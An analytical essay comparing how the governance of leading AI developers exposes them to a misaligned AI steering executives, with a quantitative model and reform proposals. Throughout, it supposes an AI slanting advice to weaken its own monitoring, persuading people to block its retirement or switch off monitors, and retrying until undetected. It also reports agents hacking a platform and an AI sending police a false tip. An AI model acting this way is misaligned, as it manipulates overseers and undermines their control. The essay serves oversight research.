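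As AI agents take over more work, a walkout by employees will threaten the board less, but this helps the board only if the agents obey it. A dismissed chief executive with 700 loyal employees can take them to a competitor, but one with loyal agents, or one whom a misaligned AI prefers, might keep control of the company's computers. A board therefore needs to know in advance who could withdraw a chief executive's access, and whether they could do it without the AI's help.

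### OpenAI's present structure

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it left the nonprofit in control and in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation. Microsoft owned 27% at the time of the change, and other investors and staff owned the rest.

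The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove any of them. The other shareholders, by a two-thirds vote among themselves, can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. On safety and security matters, the charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A director who voted to delay a dangerous release would therefore have a stronger legal defense than under the ordinary balancing rule.

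Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision by requiring extra precautions or halting the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general insisted on this committee, and they can apparently intervene if it neglects its job.

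This is the clearest power to stop a model that any frontier developer has given to people outside management. It is less clear whether that power covers internal use. The committee oversees safety practices in both developing and deploying models, but the published agreement specifically mentions halting a "release". A company that kept a model for its own researchers might not consider that a release, although the committee could probably still demand precautions.

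The committee also has to know about a problem before it can stop it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned management about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. Management told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A committee that learns about testing only from management might never hear such a warning.

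Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so neither board can judge the other with much independence. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Altman is a director of both. The chair of the safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business board's meetings without a vote.

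Gioino's account of an interview with Jesse Fried includes the claim that Altman selected the current board. That seems too strong, because D'Angelo, who took part in dismissing Altman, was still a director when Fried and Reiter wrote their paper. But any director who considered dismissing Altman again would remember that the others who dismissed him lost their board seats.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

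Anthropic became a public company on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders together control a separate special class of stock with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which lets them elect the other three.

The founders' stock is a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote however many other shares the founders sell or give away, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That makes it more powerful than ordinary super-voting shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so shares with ten votes each would give him only about 17% of the vote. If most of the founders can't agree, the founders' share votes in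 the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

An AI would have to influence most of the seven founders, not just Amodei, to gain the backing of this share. That offers some protection, but the founders have worked together for years and two of them are siblings, so their judgements are unlikely to be independent.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and its majority of four seats out of seven depends on filling all four. One was still empty in late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company's certificate at the time let the chief executive break a tie. Amodei could not have done so where he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote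 on his own dismissal. But he could have settled a tied vote on other matters, such as how closely to monitor a model.

The trust's power over one of its four seats has a further limit. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, 凤凰网 reported. Relying too heavily on an AI probably isn't misconduct, so if the trust tried to replace the director in this seat for that reason, the committee could object and employees could vote to keep the director. The committee's members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need an independent committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of its board.

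*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff defeated its board by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on a seat that could decide who controls the board. A vote is less destructive than a walkout and gives the trust a chance to make its case first. But the vote also gives a misaligned AI that works with thousands of employees another way to protect a chief executive who suits it.

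The prospectus doesn't make clear which person or body has the final say over a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left such decisions to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, who had to share them with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft.

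The trust receives advance notice of certain actions that could materially affect the company, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither covers a decision to start using a new model internally or to monitor it less. The trust's recent power to request outside reviews of risk reports may be more useful against steering, because it could give the trustees evidence that management did not select.

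Once the founders' share disappears, the trust will have more influence. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making it harder for outside shareholders to replace the directors quickly. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees in late October were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could probably tell if a chief executive was behaving strangely, but they might need help to judge whether a model's test results had been slanted.

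### Alphabet, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Alibaba

The other large developers have no mission directors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board and together hold a little over half the votes. Neither runs the company, so a chief executive who had fallen under an AI's influence would still answer to two people with the power to replace the board. Their independence matters only if they follow the company's work closely and get their information from different sources than the chief executive does.

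Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder. He owns roughly 13% of the shares but held about 61% of the votes in 2025. The board could formally dismiss him, but he could then elect a new board. Directors can still argue with him, resign or tell shareholders what they know. Elon Musk has a similar position at xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes.

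Microsoft's governance is the closest to that of an ordinary public company. Each share has one vote, no shareholder has control, and all directors stand for election every year. Satya Nadella is both chair and chief executive, but he doesn't have enough votes to keep his job by outvoting the other shareholders. Investors can restrain a chief executive, but mainly one who is losing money. They may not object to an AI that recommends faster releases and lighter monitoring.

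At Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, a partnership made up largely of senior managers can nominate a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. This is almost the reverse of a mission trust, because managers have a large say in who supervises them. The Chinese state is a more important outside check. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the public, but exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

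| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who first decides on release | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The board | Management | The board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board | The chief executive or a designate | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding over half the votes | The board | Management, after internal review | The board |
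| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, unless Zuckerberg replaces it | Management | The board, unless Zuckerberg replaces it |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | The board, unless Musk replaces it | Management | The board, unless Musk replaces it |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | The board | Senior executives or their delegates | The board |
| Alibaba | Shareholders, with a majority nominated by the partnership | The board | Management | The board, and regulators for public services |

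Apart from the OpenAI committee's authority, most of these powers to stop a release are part of the general authority any board has over its company. A board can also order management not to start using a model internally, but it would have to ask about the model first. A release has a date and an announcement, which give directors an occasion to raise questions, but internal use may begin with a few researchers and spread for weeks before anyone thinks of it as a decision.

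### The case for and against mission directors

The main argument for mission directors is that investors' directors have a reason to neglect safety. An AI pushing for fewer restrictions can often show that they cost money. This argument should have less influence on a trustee who owns no shares and has been told to consider consequences far beyond the company. Mission directors can also support a cautious chief executive. Investors find it harder to punish a delay if they don't control the board.

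Critics have usually worried that mission directors will do too little, because no one pays them more for pursuing the mission well, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree, but add that such directors may also do too much, because nobody can easily remove them. Their example from outside AI is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement held until 2021, when the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever stock. In 2022, Unilever arranged for the Israeli company to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Like OpenAI's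 directors, Ben & Jerry's directors upset the owners and ended up further from their own goal.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of stockholders can dissolve the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" should make the trustees back off if investors strongly objected to their plans. But investors might object most strongly to an expensive delay, and safety could require one. Fried and Reiter think that partly insulated directors are less likely to cause a disaster for investors, but they concede in their longer paper that the switch makes it more likely that the trust will do too little.

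The details of the stockholders' power to overrule the trust are also uncertain. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the terms of this apparent power. In October 2026, loops could not find the power in the company's certificate and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which was still unpublished. If the founders' 50.1% counts toward the required majority, public investors can no longer overrule the trust without the founders. The founders would then have a partial veto over both the trust and its removal.

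The evidence against mission directors is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had them in this form, and one was an ice cream company. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Their claim that OpenAI became less safe rests largely on who left, some of whom might have left anyway. They also judge the directors partly by the harm to investors, but that harm matters much less if the alternative is releasing a dangerous model. In a footnote, they say they don't know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's directors are so hard to remove.

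Mission directors answer to very few people, which is a more serious weakness against AI steering. At Anthropic, up to five trustees elect the majority of the board and choose their own successors. Frazier called relying on them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. If an AI adviser won over most of the trustees as well as the chief executive, no larger group of voters would be in place to replace them. Shareholder votes are a clumsy alternative, and they provide no check at companies with a controlling founder.

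Mission directors may also know too little. They have other jobs, and most of what they read about a model comes from the people whose decisions they are supposed to check. OpenAI's old board had more authority than almost any other board in the industry, but it learned about ChatGPT after its release. Even wiser directors would have needed their own technical staff, regular meetings with safety researchers without executives present, and access to original test results.

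Even well-informed directors control only their own company. Fried and Reiter argue that if one developer's directors turn down a profitable opportunity for the sake of the mission, competitors without such directors will take it. An AI could use this race-pressure argument on these directors as easily as on a chief executive. The argument is weaker when the decision concerns the company's oversight of its own models. For example, a competitor gains little if Anthropic or OpenAI keeps a second, independent record of what its AI tells its executives.

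### Audits that report to the board

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and about 20 technology executives and investors signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai were among those present. According to Görgen, the part the White House released encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions by AI agents, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor's reports go to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board, and not to any public authority. The commitment is "morally binding", with no stated penalty for breaking it.

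An outside auditor could help a board that wanted to check its chief executive. The auditor might tell OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust-elected directors something that management had missed. At Meta, the auditor would report to a board chaired by the chief executive, who can replace every other member. If an AI had steered him into weakening oversight of it, the auditor would be warning directors who depend on him for their seats.

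Companies still have legal duties to outsiders, such as submitting the confidential summaries that California requires. The federal government has also become stricter about incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and misused government websites, the White House told companies that they must report security incidents and repair any harm, a process it called "not optional", as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026). Outsiders can notice a false police tip, but a chief executive's decision to monitor a model less closely would produce no incident to report. An auditor might be the first outsider to find out, and under the White House commitment would tell only the board.

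## How the conditions combine, and how developers compare

How much any one condition raises exposure depends on the others. An auditor who reports to the board can't do much if the chief executive can replace the board, and even a strong board offers little protection if its members read the same AI summary as the chief executive. Some simple arithmetic shows how the conditions interact.

### A model of exposure

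Suppose a misaligned AI wants its developer to make one particular decision, such as reducing the monitoring of its agents. Slanted advice has to reach the leader, the leader has to accept it, and nobody must stop the decision afterwards. If r is the chance that the advice reaches the leader and a is the chance that the leader accepts it, then

exposure = r × a × [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)].

Here c is the chance that the leader can make the decision alone, and d is the chance that a check blocks it when the leader can't. The part in square brackets is the chance that nothing stops the decision. It simplifies to 1 − d(1 − c), so even a perfect check can stop only decisions the leader can't make alone.

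In two hypothetical companies, r is 0.5 and a is 0.4, so one attempt in five leaves the leader wanting the outcome the AI is steering toward. One company has a founder who can usually act alone, and a board that blocks half of the bad decisions it sees. The other has a committee that must approve nearly everything and that blocks 80% of bad decisions if its members have their own evidence.

| Company | c | d | Chance that nothing stops the decision | Exposure |
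|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Founder-run | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Committee-run, members have their own evidence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| Committee-run, members rely on the leader's AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.164 |

The committee-run company starts with less than a third of the founder-run company's exposure, but it loses 87% of that advantage if the committee relies on the same AI as the chief executive. Sharing an AI doesn't change the committee's members or votes, so an outsider who compared the two companies' charters would not notice the loss.

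Stix and colleagues recommend a "Swiss cheese" approach to internal deployment, in which a company combines several imperfect safeguards so that each catches some of what the others miss. If three safeguards each missed half of all bad decisions and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss an eighth. If all three depended on one AI's account of the facts, they could all miss the same decisions, and together they could still miss half.

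The inputs are guesses, because nobody has measured any of them at a frontier developer. The model also treats acceptance and review as independent events, although an argument good enough to convince a chief executive may also convince a committee. The model is more useful for comparing reforms than for estimating the danger at a real company.

### How the conditions combine

Each of the seven conditions changes at least one term in the model, and most of them could also lower exposure in some circumstances.

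| Condition | Main effect in the model | How it could lower exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated authority | Raises c | The leader can shut down a suspect model quickly |
| Secrecy | Lowers d | The AI may know less about the company's safeguards |
| Ambition and grievance | Raises a | An ambitious leader may resent depending on an AI |
| Isolation from dissent | Raises a and lowers d | None that is obvious |
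| AI in place of staff | Raises r and lowers d | A reliable AI might refuse a bad order |
| Weak boards | Lowers d, and may raise c | A passive board is less likely to block a necessary shutdown |
| Race pressure | Raises a and c, and lowers d | Rivals' releases can expose a false estimate of their progress |

Race pressure can do the most damage because it affects several terms at once. Suppose it makes the committee-run company's leader a little more receptive, raising a from 0.4 to 0.5. Suppose also that urgent decisions start to skip the committee, raising c from 0.1 to 0.3, and that hurried reviewers catch less, lowering d from 0.8 to 0.6. Each change would seem reasonable to the person who approved it, and none alone would raise exposure above 0.092, but together they raise it from 0.056 to 0.145.

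Finding better directors may accomplish little at a company whose founder can make most decisions without their consent. If the founder-run company replaced its mediocre board with one that blocked every bad decision it saw, exposure would fall only from 0.18 to 0.16, because the founder would still make 80% of decisions alone. Limiting the founder's power without improving the board would lower it to 0.11. Matching the committee-run company on both c and d would lower it to 0.056.

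A leader who is hard to persuade can offset a lot of concentrated authority. The founder-run company would be as safe as the committee-run one if its founder accepted slanted advice about one time in eight, rather than two times in five. But acceptance varies between decisions, which a single value for a doesn't show. A founder might accept 10% of the recommendations that conflict with an existing plan and 60% of those that support it. A misaligned AI could then focus on recommendations that fit the founder's existing plans.

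### Strong founders and many targets

The strongest argument for a powerful founder is that founders can stop things as well as start them. The model counts only decisions that the AI wants the company to make, but an AI might also want to prevent a decision, such as one to retire an AI model.

Suppose seven people must all agree to retire the model, and the AI has an independent 10% chance of winning over each of them. The chance that it wins over at least one, and so blocks the retirement, is 52%. If a founder could decide alone, the AI would have to win over the founder, which is less likely even at the 40% used above. Requiring unanimous agreement to prevent a hasty release can therefore also block a necessary shutdown. The founder's advantage is greatest when the founder already suspects the model, which is least likely if the model has been steering the founder for months.

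A company could avoid most of this problem by requiring several people to agree before it loosens monitoring, while letting any one of them tighten monitoring or suspend a model. This would cause more false alarms. A misaligned AI might also persuade someone to suspend a model that was monitoring it, so the rule should probably require the company to replace any monitor it switches off.

Critics of shared authority also point out that more decision-makers give an AI more people to try to persuade. This is a serious problem if any one of them can give the AI what it wants, but much less of a problem if several must agree. If seven executives can each exempt a project from monitoring, and the AI has a 20% chance of persuading each, it has a 79% chance of getting the exemption from someone. If four of the seven must agree, the chance is only about 3%.

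The 3% figure again depends on the seven judging independently. If one briefing persuades either all of them or none, the vote offers no more protection than a single executive would.

### Which single change helps most?

A company can't judge its reforms by whether they stop a single attempt at steering, because an AI can easily try again after a leader ignores its advice. A committee that blocks a decision might ask where the bad advice came from.

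Suppose every blocked decision exposes the AI and ends its efforts, while every piece of advice the leader ignores leaves it free to try again. The chance that it eventually succeeds before anyone catches it is

success ÷ (success + blocked) = 1 − d(1 − c).

Reach and acceptance cancel out. They affect how long the AI has to wait, but not whether it succeeds in the end.

| Change | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
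|---|---:|---:|
| **Founder-run company** | 0.180 | 0.90 |
| Advice reaches the founder half as often | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| The board blocks every bad decision it sees | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| The founder can act alone 10% of the time, not 80% | 0.110 | 0.55 |
| **Committee-run company that shares one AI** | 0.164 | 0.82 |
| Advice reaches the leader half as often | 0.082 | 0.82 |
| The leader can never act alone | 0.160 | 0.80 |
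| The committee gets its own evidence | 0.056 | 0.28 |

Giving the committee evidence not prepared by the leader's AI is the largest improvement in the table, cutting exposure by about two-thirds whether the AI tries once or many times. At the founder-run company, keeping AI advice away from the founder works best against a single attempt, but requiring someone else's consent works better against repeated attempts.

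The figures for repeated attempts overstate how well checks work, because most blocked proposals look like ordinary disagreements. If only one blocked decision in ten exposed the AI, a persistent AI would succeed about 80% of the time even at the committee-run company with its own evidence. When a committee rejects a bad recommendation, it should therefore also find out which system produced it and whether that system has made similar ones.

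Independent evidence does little against an alliance unless the committee can also keep its sources, and block the decision, without the leader's permission.

### What governance indices measure

The most relevant published comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

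Only one of the four governance indicators behind these grades concerns company structure. The other three concern whistleblowing, which means the grades measure something rather different from exposure. Panelists chose their own weights, so readers cannot tell how much of Anthropic's B came from its trust and how much from its whistleblowing rules. For Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, the entry on structure is effectively just "for-profit company". Meta's entry therefore gave the panel no information about Mark Zuckerberg's power to replace the company's board, which may be the most important fact about Meta's exposure.

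The Future of Life Institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar averages, at 5.7, 5.6 and 5.4, but differed on whether staff have a separate channel for reporting senior executives, for example directly to a board committee. An employee who thinks the chief executive is under an AI's influence needs this kind of channel. OpenAI and Google scored 10 on this item, while Anthropic and Meta scored 0, though a 0 can also mean that a company published nothing on the subject. Anthropic was the only one of the four to score 10 for letting investigators hold a two-way conversation with an anonymous whistleblower.

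The index's section on safety frameworks is closer to the subject, although it has a separate grade. It draws on indicators from SaferAI, a research nonprofit, and records who decides whether to deploy a model, who can challenge the decision, who audits the process and who oversees it. These items correspond roughly to c and d. Neither section records whether an AI drafted the evidence that the overseers read. In the example, that factor made the difference between 0.056 and 0.164.

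The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official statements are true. It tried to fill some gaps with a survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Few of the others answered its three questions about internal deployment. OpenAI did, disclosing that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Executives may therefore have been consulting it before the tests were complete.

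### Comparing the leading developers

The comparison of exposure below leaves out acceptance, because outsiders can't reliably measure a leader's personality. It covers formal authority, board independence, openness about internal AI use, and dependence on AI for advice and review. On each factor, a company gets 0 points if the evidence suggests low exposure, 1 if it is mixed, and 2 if it suggests high exposure. A range means important evidence is missing or conflicting.

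**Formal authority.** OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can reverse that decision. OpenAI gets 0–1 because it is unclear whether the committee's power to halt a release covers internal use.

At Anthropic, management still decides, but under the April 2026 version of its scaling policy, the board and the trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway. This is a sensible protection against an AI that exploits race pressure, but an AI could avoid triggering it by basing its argument on reassuring test results instead. Anthropic scores 1.

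Google DeepMind's framework mentions several councils, but the Future of Life Institute could not identify who makes the final decision or which body could halt a deployment against executives' wishes. Google DeepMind gets 0–2. Meta's framework lets its chief AI officer approve a model and doesn't specify any power for the board over that decision. Zuckerberg could replace the directors anyway. xAI's framework doesn't name a decision-maker, and xAI's founder controls the parent company. Meta and xAI each get 2.

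**Independence of the board.** According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, although the trust elects most of the directors. The reporter Cory Weinberg wrote, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. Attending lets them question executives directly. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, but that doesn't guarantee them independent information. The company gets 0–1 because founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

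Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its agreement with California. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to add a Foundation director who isn't on the business's board, and Paul Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI scores 1, as does Google, whose founders control the votes but don't run the company. Meta and xAI score 2.

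**Openness about internal use.** Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover internal use and has let METR's evaluators inside, though it redacted much of their key evidence in one assessment. OpenAI has described publicly how it monitors its internal coding agents, and it candidly answered the survey question about late testing. Both get 0–1. Google and Meta took part in METR's assessment in the spring, and their safety frameworks now mention internal use, but they have published less, so they get 1. xAI has said it intends to publish information about its internal use of AI, but it did not return this year's survey, so it gets 2.

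Even the best score here shows only how a developer compares with the others. Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that no public evidence showed whether companies applied less scrutiny to models they used internally. Companies have disclosed more since then, mostly about coding agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI both score 2 for dependence on AI. Anthropic's models write and review most of its code. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and as a warning that the business will lose to rivals if this fails. That plan would make Anthropic more dependent on its models. OpenAI uses one of its most capable reasoning models to monitor its coding agents, and Sam Altman has an agent that decides which problems reach him first.

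Meta gets 1–2 because Zuckerberg is building his own AI agent, but little is known about AI's role in Meta's safety reviews. Google also gets 1–2, and xAI could be from 0 to 2. No company has disclosed whether its leaders consult AI when they decide to release a model or change how it is monitored, so all of these scores are based on evidence of AI use in other kinds of work.

| Developer | Formal authority | Board independence | Openness | Dependence on AI |
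|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 0–1 | 1 | 0–1 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0–2 |

OpenAI ranks slightly ahead of Anthropic if only formal authority counts, and behind it if only the board counts. The next table shows the average score under three other sets of weights. A higher score means more exposure.

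| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four equal | 0.75–1.25 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.75–1.5 | 1.5–1.75 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Authority and board only | 0.5–1.0 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.5–1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dependence on AI 70%, others 10% each | 1.5–1.7 | 1.5–1.7 | 0.9–1.8 | 1.2–1.9 | 0.6–2.0 |

The companies fall into two tiers, whether the conditions are weighted equally or all the weight goes to the people who can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have lower exposure than Meta and xAI, though Google's range reaches the edge of the higher-exposure tier. The evidence doesn't support ranking the companies within either tier. The Future of Life Institute placed Anthropic a full grade above OpenAI on governance, but its grade includes whistleblowing policies and how the companies treated people who spoke up.

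If dependence on AI matters most, there is no reliable order, because all five ranges overlap. xAI could have the lowest exposure or the highest, and its low end reflects how little it has published. Anthropic and OpenAI score badly partly because they have described their use of AI in detail, so ranking developers by the most favourable reading of every gap in the public record would reward them for disclosing less.

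Dependence could reasonably be given a high weight, because in the model a committee that relied on the leader's AI was nearly as exposed as a founder who could act alone. If OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's board gets its evidence mainly from AI summaries that management supplies, much of its apparent advantage over Meta could disappear.

The companies would therefore benefit from different reforms. Under the model, Meta and xAI would benefit from requiring consent from someone the founder can't dismiss, at least for decisions that loosen the monitoring of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI already have people with some formal independence, so they would gain more by giving those people staff who read original test results. Google could start by making clear who decides.

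Microsoft isn't in the index, and the Chinese developers have published too little to be scored on most of these points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no public safety framework of their own, though the Future of Life Institute cautions that regulations in China give companies there less reason to publish voluntary commitments.

### Do formal rules predict conduct?

Ellen Aprill also told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to disclose much. Comparing developers by their published rules can mislead when companies don't follow those rules in spirit. OpenAI's old board had full legal authority over its chief executive, but he was reinstated within five days of the board firing him.

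The index's panel found a similar gap in whistleblowing, where it thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta was the clearest case, because its policy scored fairly well but the company had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging it. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Because management could rewrite these pledges, they offered less protection than rules that need an outsider's consent to change.

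Developers can also behave better than their rules require. Anthropic delayed its next model in November although no published rule obliged it to, and a founder with complete control might listen carefully to staff. But good conduct that depends on the leader's judgement is a weak defence against an AI that is trying to change that judgement.

Companies could supply better evidence by publishing how often a check had changed a decision. If an active committee would normally send back one proposal in five, it would approve 15 in a row only about 4% of the time, so a long run of approvals would be a reason to ask what the committee was reading. The committee might still be effective, because managers who expect tough questions may drop their worst proposals before the meeting. The company would therefore also need to count the proposals that managers withdrew or rewrote after the committee's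 staff had seen the original results.
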